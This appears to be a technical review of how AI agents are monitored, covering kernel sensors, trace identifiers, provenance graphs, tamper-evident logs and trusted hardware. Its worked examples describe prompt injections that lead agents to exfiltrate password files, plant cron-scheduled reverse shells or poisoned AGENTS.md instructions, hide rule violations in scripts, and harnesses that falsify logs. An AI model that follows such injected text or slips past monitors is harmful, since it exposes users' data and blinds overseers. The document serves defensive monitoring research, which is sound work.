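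4. A busy machine makes far too many system calls to keep them all. AgentSight tracks which process started which, beginning with the agent, and discards events from every process outside that tree while still in the kernel. eBPF programs keep this sort of state in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that several programs can share.
5. The remaining events go into a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue. An ordinary program outside the kernel, in what engineers call user space, reads the queue and reassembles replies that arrived in pieces.

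Where such a sensor attaches determines whether it can also block operations. Hooks in the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework run before a sensitive operation completes and can refuse it. Galletta treats tracepoints and kprobes as suitable only for observation. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use tracepoints to kill a process that breaks a rule, but only after the forbidden operation has happened. If a process deletes a file, for example, killing it may prevent further deletions but can't restore that file.

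Galletta's own system can block a sequence of steps that are harmless individually. His example rule kills a process that reads an SSH key (a login credential for other machines), connects to another machine's login port, and then tries to start a program. The rule tracks each process separately, and Galletta assumes the attacker won't deliberately spread the steps across several processes. An agent may do this unintentionally because it often runs each command as a new process, so rules for agents need to follow the whole process tree.

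The text probes have tighter limits than the system-call probes. An eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack, its working memory. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with separate scratch buffers, but still caps each captured piece of encrypted traffic at roughly 128 KiB. It marks the pieces it cuts short, so an investigator knows that text is missing, but the missing text might include an injected instruction.

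The probe also has to be attached to the right function. An agent may contain its own copy of the encryption library with the function names removed, or use another library, as programs written in Go normally do. A probe on OpenSSL would then capture no text. Bao and colleagues say adapting AgentLoupe to another agent only requires attaching to the correct entry point, but someone has to find that entry point and check it after updates. An agent that connects to a model on the same machine without encryption may never call the library.

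Kernel sensors need the cooperation of whoever administers the machine, but not of the agent's developer. That rules them out for agents that run entirely on a vendor's servers. They also depend on the kernel version. AgentLoupe's text scanning needs Linux 5.17 or later, and Cui and colleagues built two versions of their sensor's storage so the sensor could run on kernels without the newer features.

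### Sensors outside the agent's machine

A network sensor receives a copy of the traffic at a switch or router. It records the addresses, ports, times and sizes of connections, and often the name of the server, but not the encrypted contents. In the example of the compromised email tool, it would have shown 2.3 megabytes going to the mail service, but not who received the messages. It can't distinguish an agent's traffic from that of a person using the same laptop. Installing it requires only the network administrator's cooperation, and updates to the agent rarely affect it. Because it receives only a copy, it can't block traffic, but a firewall on the same route can.

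Cloud services write their audit logs when a request reaches them, wherever it came from, so these logs are the best place to find a stolen token in use. A typical record doesn't include the reason for the request. Coverage depends on the service and its settings; Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns that on. Records can arrive minutes after the event, so they can't be used to block a request, but the service's permission system can block it.

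For a closed model, only the provider can record the full reasoning and the activations. The provider can also compare agents across many customers, refuse a request, or suspend an account. But it receives tool results only as the harness reports them, so the false "sent" from the compromised email tool would mislead it too. Customers can't install their own sensors at the provider, so they depend on what it chooses to share.

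### Stable boundaries or the framework?

AgentSight argues for collecting data at the edges of the system. An agent can act on its machine only through the kernel, and it usually reaches its model over a network. These interfaces lie outside the agent's own code and change slowly, while frameworks change often. A sensor in the framework also cannot follow what the agent does once it runs a shell command.

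Sensors in the framework can supply meaning that kernel events lack. Wong and Chen point out that a sub-agent can share a process with its parent, so a process number doesn't always identify the agent responsible. They also note that OpenTelemetry spans can carry almost any fact. But spans contain what the software reported about itself, so a span that declares a shell command doesn't prove that the command ran.

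The claim of stability holds for system calls but much less for text. Reading prompts depends on function names in an encryption library and on the providers' message formats, and a software update can change either. If the text probe stops working, the operator can still monitor system activity well but can no longer read the agent's messages.

A kernel sensor also can't check everything that operators care about. ActPlane examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give their coding agents and found 1,361 rules. About 45% concerned a command, a file access, a connection or a sequence of these, which a kernel sensor can check. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% were about reasoning or style. Coding agents do much of their work on the local machine, so the share that a kernel sensor can check is probably lower for agents that work through office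 services.

### An agent that runs a shell command

Suppose a coding agent runs `./run_tests.sh`, and the script starts a Python program that reads a file of passwords and sends it to an outside server. Framework code and hooks record the command and whatever it printed. The model provider and a gateway for model traffic receive the same text in the next prompt. None of these four directly records what the script did when it ran, though they may have its contents from an earlier turn if the agent wrote it. A kernel sensor records the shell, the Python program, the opening of the password file and the connection to the server.

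The ActPlane evaluation compared ActPlane with three systems that check tool calls. A model wrote three violations of each of 38 rules taken from 15 projects. The first made the forbidden action a direct tool call, the second put it in a script, and the third hid it in a supporting file that looked harmless when run. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, while the other three systems detected 34–40%. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the three that check tool calls scored close to zero on the hidden ones. Because the test deliberately included indirect routes, the results show that checks on tool calls fail there, but not how often agents take such routes in practice.

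The same experiment gives a reason to keep the harness involved. When ActPlane blocked an action without explaining why, the agent then complied with the rule in only 31% of the detected cases, compared with 98% when ActPlane explained the block. ActPlane passes these explanations to the model through the harness's hooks.

A kernel sensor that follows only the agent's process tree, as AgentSight does, misses processes that the agent causes to run but doesn't start itself. In a test by Bao and colleagues, an agent wrote a script that would give an attacker remote control of the machine, and set cron, the system's scheduler, to run it every hour. When cron started the script, the new process was a child of cron, not of the agent, so AgentSight's filter would discard it. Framework code would have recorded the original request and perhaps the writing of the script, but nothing afterwards. A sensor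 for the whole machine would record the attack but not connect it to the agent. AgentLoupe handles this case by labelling files that the agent writes and following the label to any process that later opens them. Docker creates a similar gap, because a background service starts the containers that an agent requests.

### An agent that works through a remote service

If the invoice agent has no shell and only calls a hosted mail service, the local kernel records just one process exchanging encrypted data with one server, perhaps over a connection opened an hour earlier. In that record, an email to the finance manager and an email to a thief differ only in size. A working text probe would recover the request. But if the model provider runs the tool on its own servers, as some do for web search, the local machine never contacts the tool, and the probe captures only what the provider reports back.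 Wong and Chen warn that missing events do not prove that nothing happened.

As with the compromised email tool, the records that matter are the agent's request and the mail service's audit log. Framework code or a hook can log the request, as can a tool gateway if the tool's traffic passes through it. It therefore makes sense to choose sensors according to where an agent acts. Monitoring a coding agent on a developer's laptop requires kernel records, while monitoring an office agent requires logs from the services it uses. Both also require records from the harness, because the other sources contain little about what the agent was asked to do. *ContractWarden* (2026), which describes another kernel-based system, similarly treats policies in the agent's runtime as a complement to a kernel monitor.

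### Agent security as a networking problem

Tran and colleagues, whose sidecar design appeared earlier, want to move most of this work to the network. They don't rely on the agent to block its own leaks because an attacker can manipulate it. Their proposal borrows from systems such as Ethane (2007), in which a central controller set the rules for a company's network and simple switches enforced them. Like Ethane, it works only if all traffic passes through an enforcement point.

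Under the proposal, an agent starts with no permission to send anything. For each task it receives capabilities, permits that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The sidecar decides the clear cases by fixed rules and passes the others to a second engine, which assesses the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar records every decision, so it also works as a sensor.

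The policy for the harder cases comes from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. In the invoice task, the agent could properly send a supplier's bank details to the finance manager but not to a currency-conversion service, even if it has permission to contact both.

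This design would capture activity that kernel sensors record poorly. It would show every message between agents on different machines and every call to a remote tool, along with the stated purpose, in one format for all frameworks. Tran and colleagues acknowledge several blind spots. The sidecar can't follow data into an outside service, and a manipulated agent may give it false context. Incoming traffic is harder to check than outgoing traffic because a malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can read. This gap is serious because injected instructions often arrive in incoming content.

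The design also lists file access among the actions the sidecar intercepts, but reading a local file creates no network traffic to intercept. The harness would have to send its file requests through the sidecar, and even then a script it starts could still read files directly. In the shell example, the sidecar might stop the passwords from leaving but would have no record of the Python program opening the file. Tran and colleagues present a reference design without an implementation or measurements, so its effectiveness is unknown.

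### Collection points and layers

In this table, "yes" means a working sensor records most of the layer's important events directly, and "part" means it records some of them or only second-hand reports of them. The ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms above. "Audit logs" includes those of services such as mail.

| Layer | Framework code | Hooks and export | Gateway | Kernel sensors | Network sensors | Audit logs | Model provider |
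|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | No | No | Yes |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Part |
| Memory and retrieval | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No | Part | Part |
| Tools | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Part |
| Other agents | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No | No | Part |
| Operating system | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network | Part | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | No |
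| Identities | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Yes | Part |
| Cloud account | No | No | Part | No | No | Yes | No |
| *Can it block?* | Yes | Hooks only | Yes | Through LSM hooks | No | No | Yes |

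## How are records from different layers joined into one account?

An investigator can manually match the four records of the invoice agent's email. But a coding agent may start thousands of processes in an afternoon, so software has to do most of the joining.

Joining records is easiest when they all contain a shared identifier. If they don't, software can infer the links afterwards from timing and content, or the kernel can label whatever the agent accesses.

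### Passing an identifier from call to call

Engineers who run websites made of many cooperating programs faced this problem long before agents existed. Their solution was to send an identifier along with each request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that maintains the web's common formats, defines a header called `traceparent` for this purpose:

```
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
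```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole task. The next 16 are the parent ID, which identifies the span that made the request. The last two show whether the caller may have recorded its side of the request. A program that receives the header creates its own span, keeps the trace ID, and replaces the parent ID with its own span's ID before it calls anything else. If the header is missing or unreadable, the program starts a new trace.

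In the invoice task, the spans around the email might look like this, with shortened IDs:

```
span                   trace ID   span ID   parent ID
agent run              4bf9       a1        (none)
  model call           4bf9       b2        a1
  send_email call      4bf9       c3        a1
    mail tool server   4bf9       d4        c3
```

Software can rebuild this tree from the ID columns alone, even if the machines' clocks disagree. The trees are usually manageable in size. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in agents, reports that they typically have tens to a few hundred spans, and that one run of a database assistant had 64.

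When an agent calls a tool, it often connects to an MCP server on its own machine without using HTTP, so there is no header to hold the identifier. The identifier goes inside the message instead, in a field called `_meta`, and both sides must use the same name for it. Cole, in a proposal for a related protocol, gives the example of one program writing `_meta.traceparent` while the other uses `_meta.otel.traceparent`, which would break the link without causing an error. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains MCP, fixed the names in the 28 July 2026 version of its standard. With matching names, one trace can follow a tool call from the agent through the MCP server to any services that server calls.

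The standard specifies which names to use when sending trace identifiers, but it doesn't require developers to send them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the project's Ruby toolkit passes the identifiers through unchanged, and developers have to connect them to their own tracing software. Langfuse, which makes such software, warns that the agent and the server produce separate traces by default. Support is improving, and version 2 of the `mcp` package passes the identifiers on natively, according to the agent framework Strands Agents. For now, an operator has to test each tool to find out whether the trace continues beyond it.

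The July version also removed the session ID that MCP servers used to issue and clients sent back with every later request. Operators could group a server's logs by this ID. A server that keeps state between calls can now issue its own handle, such as a shopping basket ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle appears in both sides' records and can link them, but only if the operator records tool arguments.

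Agents that message each other can pass trace identifiers in the same way. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can put the sender's trace context into the message and restore it when the recipient reads it. Developers have to set this up themselves. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) found that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, had native tracing or a shared ID for a task that involves several agents. MCP's new naming rule partly makes up for the lack of native tracing, but it doesn't provide a shared task ID.

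A trace ID also doesn't show who asked for the work. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for connecting agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes sending the ID of the user who delegated authority alongside the trace ID, in a companion field called baggage. Every service in the chain could then record which user it acted for, but all of them, including outside services, would also receive an employee's identifier. W3C forbids personal information in the trace headers themselves.

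### Where the chain breaks

A trace ID reaches the end of a task only if every program that handles the task passes it on. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, measured how often programs fail to do this on the large video platform where they work. In July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services had at least one point where work continued without its trace ID. In a typical case, one program puts a task in a queue without the trace ID, and the program that picks it up starts a new trace. The task still succeeds, so ordinary tests don't reveal the fault.

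These were web services, not agents, but agent systems also use queues, retries and background tasks. Copying the identifier into everything would create false links. A batch that combines work from several requests, for example, has no single parent. A trace without a parent is also poor evidence of a fault. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to have no parent, and only 15.6% had lost the identifier of a user's request. Another 53.3% had nothing to do with a user's request or had been detached on purpose by developers. Most of the rest came from mismatched settings or from helper programs that had no identity of their own.

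*Backstitch* repairs such breaks by replaying traffic to find out which calls a request causes, then changing the code. Over 112 days at a large company, the break rate across the platform's monitored calls fell from 20.12% to 8.55%, which still left breaks at about one call in twelve.

For agents that run commands, the most important break in the trace is at the shell. A harness could put the trace ID in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start, but most programs would ignore it. The kernel's records contain process numbers and file names, not trace IDs, and a malicious script has no reason to pass an identifier on. The monitoring system therefore needs another way to connect an agent's request to what the machine did.

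### Inferring the links afterwards

AgentSight, the kernel-based system from the previous section, captures both the agent's exchanges with the model and its activity on the machine. Zheng and colleagues use three kinds of evidence to join the two:

- **Process lineage.** The process tree that AgentSight uses as a filter also lets it trace a program back to the agent through any number of shells and scripts.
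- **Time.** It associates an action with a model's reply if the action follows within a short window, which is between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the system calls that follow. If the model writes `curl` and an address, and a process then connects to that address, the two probably belong together.

A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, then reads the joined trace and returns a plain-language explanation and a confidence score.

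Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection. They told a coding agent to download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions. It read `/etc/passwd`, which lists the machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server in what looked like a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events from the first web request to the theft and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit the task.

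Merging the events made the trace much easier to read and gave the second model the evidence it needed to spot the mismatch. But because the case study covers one attack, a monitor that gave every trace a high score would also have passed. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for the links or the second model's verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together establish causes definitively, but this is too strong. Suppose a model asks for `./run_tests.sh`, and three minutes into the tests a script opens a file of passwords. The delay is far outside the window and the file's name doesn't appear in the model's reply, which leaves only process lineage. Lineage shows that the agent's process tree opened the file, but it may not show which request was responsible if the tests ran in the background while the agent did other work. Linking events to requests is harder when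 several agents share a machine. Zheng and colleagues also monitored a team of six coding agents, which produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace revealed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked, but the paper doesn't report how many events AgentSight assigned to the wrong agent.

ExecWeave is more cautious and links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits. After an agent declares a command, ExecWeave searches for a match until three seconds pass (the default limit), the tool call finishes, or the agent declares another command. It marks any link it records as inferred and not causal. Wong and Chen argue that a wrong link can do more damage than a gap, because one agent may be blamed for what another did.

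Their tests show that this rule is safe only when the records are complete. In artificial event streams with several visible candidates, ExecWeave correctly made no link, while a version that took the nearest candidate made false links. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process and left one lookalike, ExecWeave could link the command to the lookalike.

Its portable sensor, which lists running processes at intervals, makes such gaps likely. When it listed processes every 20 milliseconds, it caught a process that lived for about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs. When it listed them every 500 milliseconds, it never caught the process. A short malicious script could therefore be missing from the records, leaving a harmless process with the same program name as the only match. In the tests, a simple comparison of program paths also did as well as ExecWeave's fairly elaborate matching.

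### Labels that travel through the machine

Inference is needed because the kernel's records don't contain anything that points to a particular prompt. AgentLoupe changes that. When it detects a new and independent prompt in the agent's traffic, it assigns a number called a chain ID to the thread that sent it. It then uses eBPF to pass that number on whenever one part of the machine hands something to another:

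1. A process that starts another process passes its label to the child.
2. A process that writes a file leaves its label on the file.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file takes the label from it.
4. A process that sends data through a socket, the kernel's end of a connection, leaves its label there, and the process that receives the data picks it up.

Every event AgentLoupe records includes the current label, so software can collect the whole chain by searching for one number. Bao and colleagues say each model interaction gets its own label, but in their first test five interactions from one session shared a chain.

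That test was the scheduled job from the previous section. At the attacker's request, the agent writes a script called `payload.sh`, which opens a reverse shell (a connection through which an outsider can type commands on the machine). The agent also adds a line to the crontab, the file that tells the scheduler what to run, and exits. An hour later, the scheduler starts a shell to run the script, and only these two files connect that shell to the agent.

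| Source of records | The request to the agent | Writing the script and schedule | The run an hour later | Link from the attacker's connection to the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Yes | The tool call, if the harness exports it | No | No |
| System logs with provenance | No | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the agent's process |
| AgentSight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AgentLoupe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

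Software that uses system logs to track which process wrote which file can follow the connection back through `payload.sh` to the agent. It can't go further because the logs contain a process number but no prompts. If the agent had worked all day for five people, an investigator would know which agent wrote the script but not whose request it was working on.

AgentSight's process-tree filter discards the scheduler's shell. Even without the filter, an hour is far longer than AgentSight's half-second window. Bao and colleagues infer both limits directly from AgentSight's design, and their reasoning seems sound. They timed AgentSight on ordinary coding tasks but did not run it on this attack, and they list such comparisons as future work.

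AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries in this test. `payload.sh` and the crontab had the label as soon as the agent wrote them, and the scheduler's process got it when it opened them. The connection, which went to a program on the same machine standing in for the attacker's server, also had the label. A language model read the chain and gave it threat level 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

The second case involved two sessions of an agent. In the first, the agent wrote an instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read when they start. The instruction was to respond to a normal query by running a command, in this case a harmless one that printed "hacked". In a later session, the agent opened the file, received an ordinary request, and ran the command without telling the user. AgentLoupe produced 126 entries across the two sessions and linked them through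 the label on `AGENTS.md`. A monitor limited to one session would have recorded only that an agent ran an odd command because of a file in its own project. With the link, an investigator would also see that the instruction came from the earlier session.

Both tests suggest that labels are a good way to follow delayed effects on one machine, but they don't establish how labels perform over weeks of normal use. AgentLoupe stores the labels in tables in kernel memory, so restarting the machine would presumably erase them, and Bao and colleagues describe no way to restore them. A label also shows only that a later process opened a file the agent had written, not that the agent's text affected what the process did.

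### Dependency explosion

If every contact passes on a label, the labels soon spread to almost everything. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and it was a known problem in system monitoring long before AI agents.

For about two decades, researchers have built systems that record provenance for a whole computer as a graph. The nodes are processes, files and connections, and each edge is an event such as a read or a write. An investigator can start at a stolen file and follow the edges back to the process that took it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in language-model agents, points out that a chronological list of events is not enough for this. The list shows the order of events but not whether one depended on another.

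Long-running processes can fill a graph with false dependencies. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, explains that a cautious graph treats each input to a process as a possible cause of every later output. If a program reads 200 files and then writes 50, the graph implies 10,000 possible dependencies, even if each output came from only one input. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that such graphs can have more than a million edges, and cites a survey of technical managers who thought an analyst could reasonably handle about 10 to 100.

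One remedy is to divide a long-running process into smaller units. Early versions required developers to annotate their source code or add a lot of instrumentation. *ProPatrol* (2018) instead learned to recognise the units from patterns of system calls. In a mail program, the unit is the email the user is reading, so a file the program writes depends on that email rather than on the whole mailbox. HADES uses each login session as a unit.

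AgentLoupe applies the same idea to prompts. Each new, independent prompt starts a new chain. If the session has already picked up a label from a poisoned `AGENTS.md`, AgentLoupe records a link from the new chain to the old one but keeps them separate. One guard stops an older label from replacing a newer one, and another blocks labels from a different session. The blocked transfers stay in the log, so an investigator can still follow them. Operators can also make labels expire after a set time and exclude noisy files.

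These rules limit the problem but probably don't solve it. For example, the scheduler runs for as long as the machine does, and under the rules above it takes the agent's label when it opens the crontab. Unrelated jobs that it starts later could then inherit the label, unless the label expires or the operator excludes the scheduler's files. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of dependency explosion remains and that they have not measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones. Measuring this would require tests with a known set of true links, ideally on a busy machine. Until someone runs them, AgentLoupe's complete chains in two staged attacks are weak evidence of how much clutter its users would face.

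*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, attributes dependency explosion to coarse records and argues that finer records address the cause, while clever algorithms only reduce the problem. This is good advice for ordinary programs, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies it to agents by recording the source of each argument in a tool call. In the invoice task, its graph might show that the recipient's address came from the user's prompt and the total from an attached PDF. If an address came from the PDF instead, a monitor would have a specific reason to raise an alert.

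Finer records help less with the model itself. At every turn, the model reads everything in its context, and any passage may affect any part of the reply. Even a perfect log would show only that the context contained the user's request, twelve invoices and a hidden instruction, not which of them led the model to send the email.

One way to test whether a suspicious passage caused a tool call is to run the step again without the passage and see whether the model still makes the call. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, cites an earlier project, AttriGuard, that uses replays to test whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted content. A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one replay proves little, and repeating every step would be expensive. Replay therefore suits investigating a few alerts better than continuous monitoring.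 Agent libOS itself claims much less. It links records only where the software explicitly connected them, and it reports which expected evidence is missing.

Provenance also cannot always be exact. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (Cheney, Ahmed and Acar, 2007) proved that even for a simple database query language, no program can always find the smallest set of inputs that an output depends on. The scripts that agents write are more general than such queries, so a provenance system for agents has to approximate. It may include so many links that they overwhelm the analyst, or leave out links needed to detect an attack.

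### Agents across several machines and organisations

AgentSight and AgentLoupe both work within one machine, where a single clock and a single kernel cover all the events. When an agent's work spreads to other machines, timestamps are the first thing to become unreliable. If the mail service's clock in the earlier example were two seconds behind, its log would show the invoice email leaving at 09:14:06.390, almost a second before the harness recorded the tool call at 09:14:07.210. A rule that looks for effects within 500 milliseconds after their cause would fail to link the email to the call.

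Operators can synchronise clocks on their own machines but not on a supplier's. They can widen the matching window, but this produces more false matches. If a service handles 20 events a second, a half-second window contains about 10 candidates, and a five-second window contains about 100. Parent and span IDs avoid the problem because they don't depend on clocks.

Network connections are a poor substitute for IDs. HADES warns that dependency explosion also happens between machines when a graph links two of them only because they communicated. A mail server communicates with every mail client in the company, so such a graph would connect the invoice agent to all of them. AgentLoupe's labels don't obviously solve this either, because they stay in the kernel of one machine, and Bao and colleagues describe no way to send them to another.

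Shared identifiers work across organisations only if they cooperate. W3C allows a company to discard an incoming trace ID and start a new trace so that outsiders can't use the ID to connect requests, though it advises doing this as rarely as possible. It also warns that an attacker could reuse someone else's trace ID to make the monitoring data useless. A sensible compromise is to assign a new ID to every request from outside and store the caller's ID next to it as an unverified claim. Two cooperating companies could then join their records without either relying on the other's IDs.

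Sampling breaks links even when the IDs match. If two companies each record one task in a hundred and choose independently, both halves of a trace will exist for only one task in ten thousand. The last part of the `traceparent` header lets the first company signal that it is recording, so the second can record the same task, but the second may ignore it.

When nobody passes a trace ID, the receiving service often has its own ID that can link the records. The mail service numbered the invoice email 6620. If the email tool returned that number with its result, the harness would record it, and an investigator could use it to find the email's entry in the mail service's log and see the second recipient. A compromised tool could return a false number, but the investigator would then find either no entry or one for a different email, and both would be warning signs. Similarly, a customer can use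 a model provider's response ID to ask the provider about a particular call.

Some links will still be missing, especially inside other companies' services, so a monitoring system needs a rule for data whose source it can't trace. Agent-Sentry treats such data as hostile. That seems right for an agent that makes payments, where a refused call delays someone by a few minutes. For a coding agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day, the same rule would probably block so much ordinary work that developers would switch it off.

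## Can the records be trusted, and what stays out of sight?

An investigator who relies on a trace assumes that nobody changed the records after the sensors wrote them (integrity) and that the sensors wrote all of them (completeness). Engineers have good methods for checking integrity, but completeness is much harder to check, partly because other companies hold some of the records an investigator would want.

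### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The logging software gives each event a hash that depends on the event's content and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i-1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is event number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Three events from the invoice agent might look like this, with invented four-digit hashes (SHA-256 produces 64 digits):

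```
        event                                     stored hash
h(0)    fixed starting value                      0000
e(1)    read invoice_17.pdf                       7c1e
e(2)    send email to archive@collector.example   b830
e(3)    task finished                             45d9
```

Suppose an intruder edits e(2) so that the email appears to have gone to the finance manager. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 19af for that event instead of b830 and knows something has changed. If the intruder also replaces b830 with 19af, the mismatch moves to e(3), because 45d9 depends on b830. To remove every mismatch, the intruder has to recompute all the later hashes too. The chain is then consistent, but it ends in a different value, say d604.

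The auditor can detect this complete rewrite only by comparing the last hash with a copy that the intruder couldn't reach. The auditor also needs that copy to detect whether someone has cut records off the end, because the shortened chain is still valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service for agents that includes a function to return the latest hash, so that operators can store it elsewhere. If they do this once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of records without being detected.

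Who keeps the copy also matters, because a company that controls both the log and the copy can rewrite both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs in general, and lists timestamping services, public transparency logs and shared ledgers as alternatives. An operator who only wants protection against intruders may need only a separate account at another cloud provider. Customers or regulators who don't trust the operator need a copy that the operator doesn't control.

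### False and missing records

A valid chain shows that nobody has altered the earlier records since the outside copy was made. It doesn't show that the records are accurate or that every event was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a logging system of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness called Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. Aider's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false records.

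Records can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains several tool calls or an argument the harness doesn't accept, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing tool calls for this reason. The fault may be uncommon elsewhere, since Dai and colleagues found misleading records in 33 of 365 unaltered cases, nearly all from SWE-agent. But the affected records looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate record of the traffic.

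Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that sealing a log cannot reveal whether events were left out of it. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. In one history, the agent sends two emails, both approved. In another, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, with the same valid hashes and signatures, so nobody who reads only that log can tell which history occurred. A single logged email without an approval would disprove the firm's claim, if the record of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, an auditor also needs evidence that no emails are missing from the log.

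### Making gaps visible

Operators can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete, but they can make many kinds of loss noticeable. One precaution is to send records promptly to separate storage where the sensor's account can add records but can't read, change or delete them. Records that haven't yet left the machine remain exposed, but this would otherwise stop the insider in the earlier example, who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a requirement of this sort, AU-9 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, as protection against unauthorised modification and deletion.

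Sequence numbers reveal losses in the middle of a log. If the log skips from record 57 to 59, record 58 was deleted or never arrived. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for forensic records in multi-agent systems, keeps a separate count for each channel, such as tool calls or memory writes. Its guarantee applies only to channels that pass through a recorder. An action that takes another route never gets a number, so it leaves no gap.

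A loss flag records that a sensor discarded events, usually because a buffer was full. It should give the number lost and the time range. An attacker may be able to cause such losses by flooding the harness with events, which *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists among the attacks that its own audit design leaves open. An investigator who sees the flag "4,000 events dropped between 09:14 and 09:15" still can't tell what happened in that minute, but knows not to take the missing records as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

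A heartbeat is a short message that a sensor sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report. Without heartbeats, an idle agent and a disabled sensor look the same. Each heartbeat should include the latest sequence number so that the receiver can also notice missing records at the end of a log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) also recommends comparing the number of events the client sent with the number the analysis system received. A mismatch could mean tampering or an ordinary network fault. An intruder with full control of the machine can fake both heartbeats and counts, so these checks catch accidents and clumsy attacks more reliably than careful attacks.

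### A second writer

Records are stronger evidence when they come from a system that neither the agent nor its harness controls. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the sandbox around the agent kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the processes that ran. The researchers checked each harness record against this ledger for entries that the harness had omitted or made up. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this check exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

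Language models did much worse when they had only the harness record. They could usually say what had gone wrong in the task, but they were poor at noticing that the record had been altered. Two of the three models tested each flagged 49% of the altered records, but one also flagged 5% of the clean records and the other 20%. The third model flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the clean ones. An operator who uses a model to review logs shouldn't rely on it to notice when a log has been altered.

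Dai and colleagues used language models to read the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. The operator therefore has to supply a second, independent record from a gateway, a kernel sensor or the audit log of the receiving service.

In Zhao's worked example, the firm compares three logs for each email. The agent logs the request, an authorization server logs the person's approval, and the mail gateway logs the delivery. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server, so the only evidence of approval comes from the agent. For another, the server's log is lost, and Zhao leaves the case undecided because the loss doesn't prove that the person never approved the email. Even when all three logs match, they can't show whether the person understood what they approved.

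Two records help only if they are independent. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of network and IT operations, warns that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. In the invoice example, the harness and the model provider would both record the false "sent", because both records come from the compromised tool.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

The logging software and the second writer both run on machines whose administrators could interfere with them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area created by the processor, reduces how much they can interfere. Even the operating system or the cloud provider's management software can't read or change the code and data inside it. A TEE may hold one program, a whole virtual machine or, on some recent chips, work running on a graphics processor.

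Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running there:

1. The processor measures the code that it loads into the protected area, in effect by hashing it.
2. It signs the measurement, along with details such as the firmware version, with a key rooted in the hardware.
3. A verifier on another machine checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version it expects.
4. If they match, the verifier releases a secret, such as the key for signing log records.

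HANSARD keeps its recorders' signing keys in a trusted execution environment, so an intruder who takes over the rest of the machine could stop the recording but couldn't sign false records.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys how far these techniques cover agents. Most of the evidence concerns single calls to a model, where a TEE can protect the prompt and the model's weights. According to the survey, these results only partly transfer to memory, tool use and cooperation between agents. A single TEE can contain an agent's harness, local memory, credentials and tool-permission checks, but it covers outside services and storage only partly or not at all.

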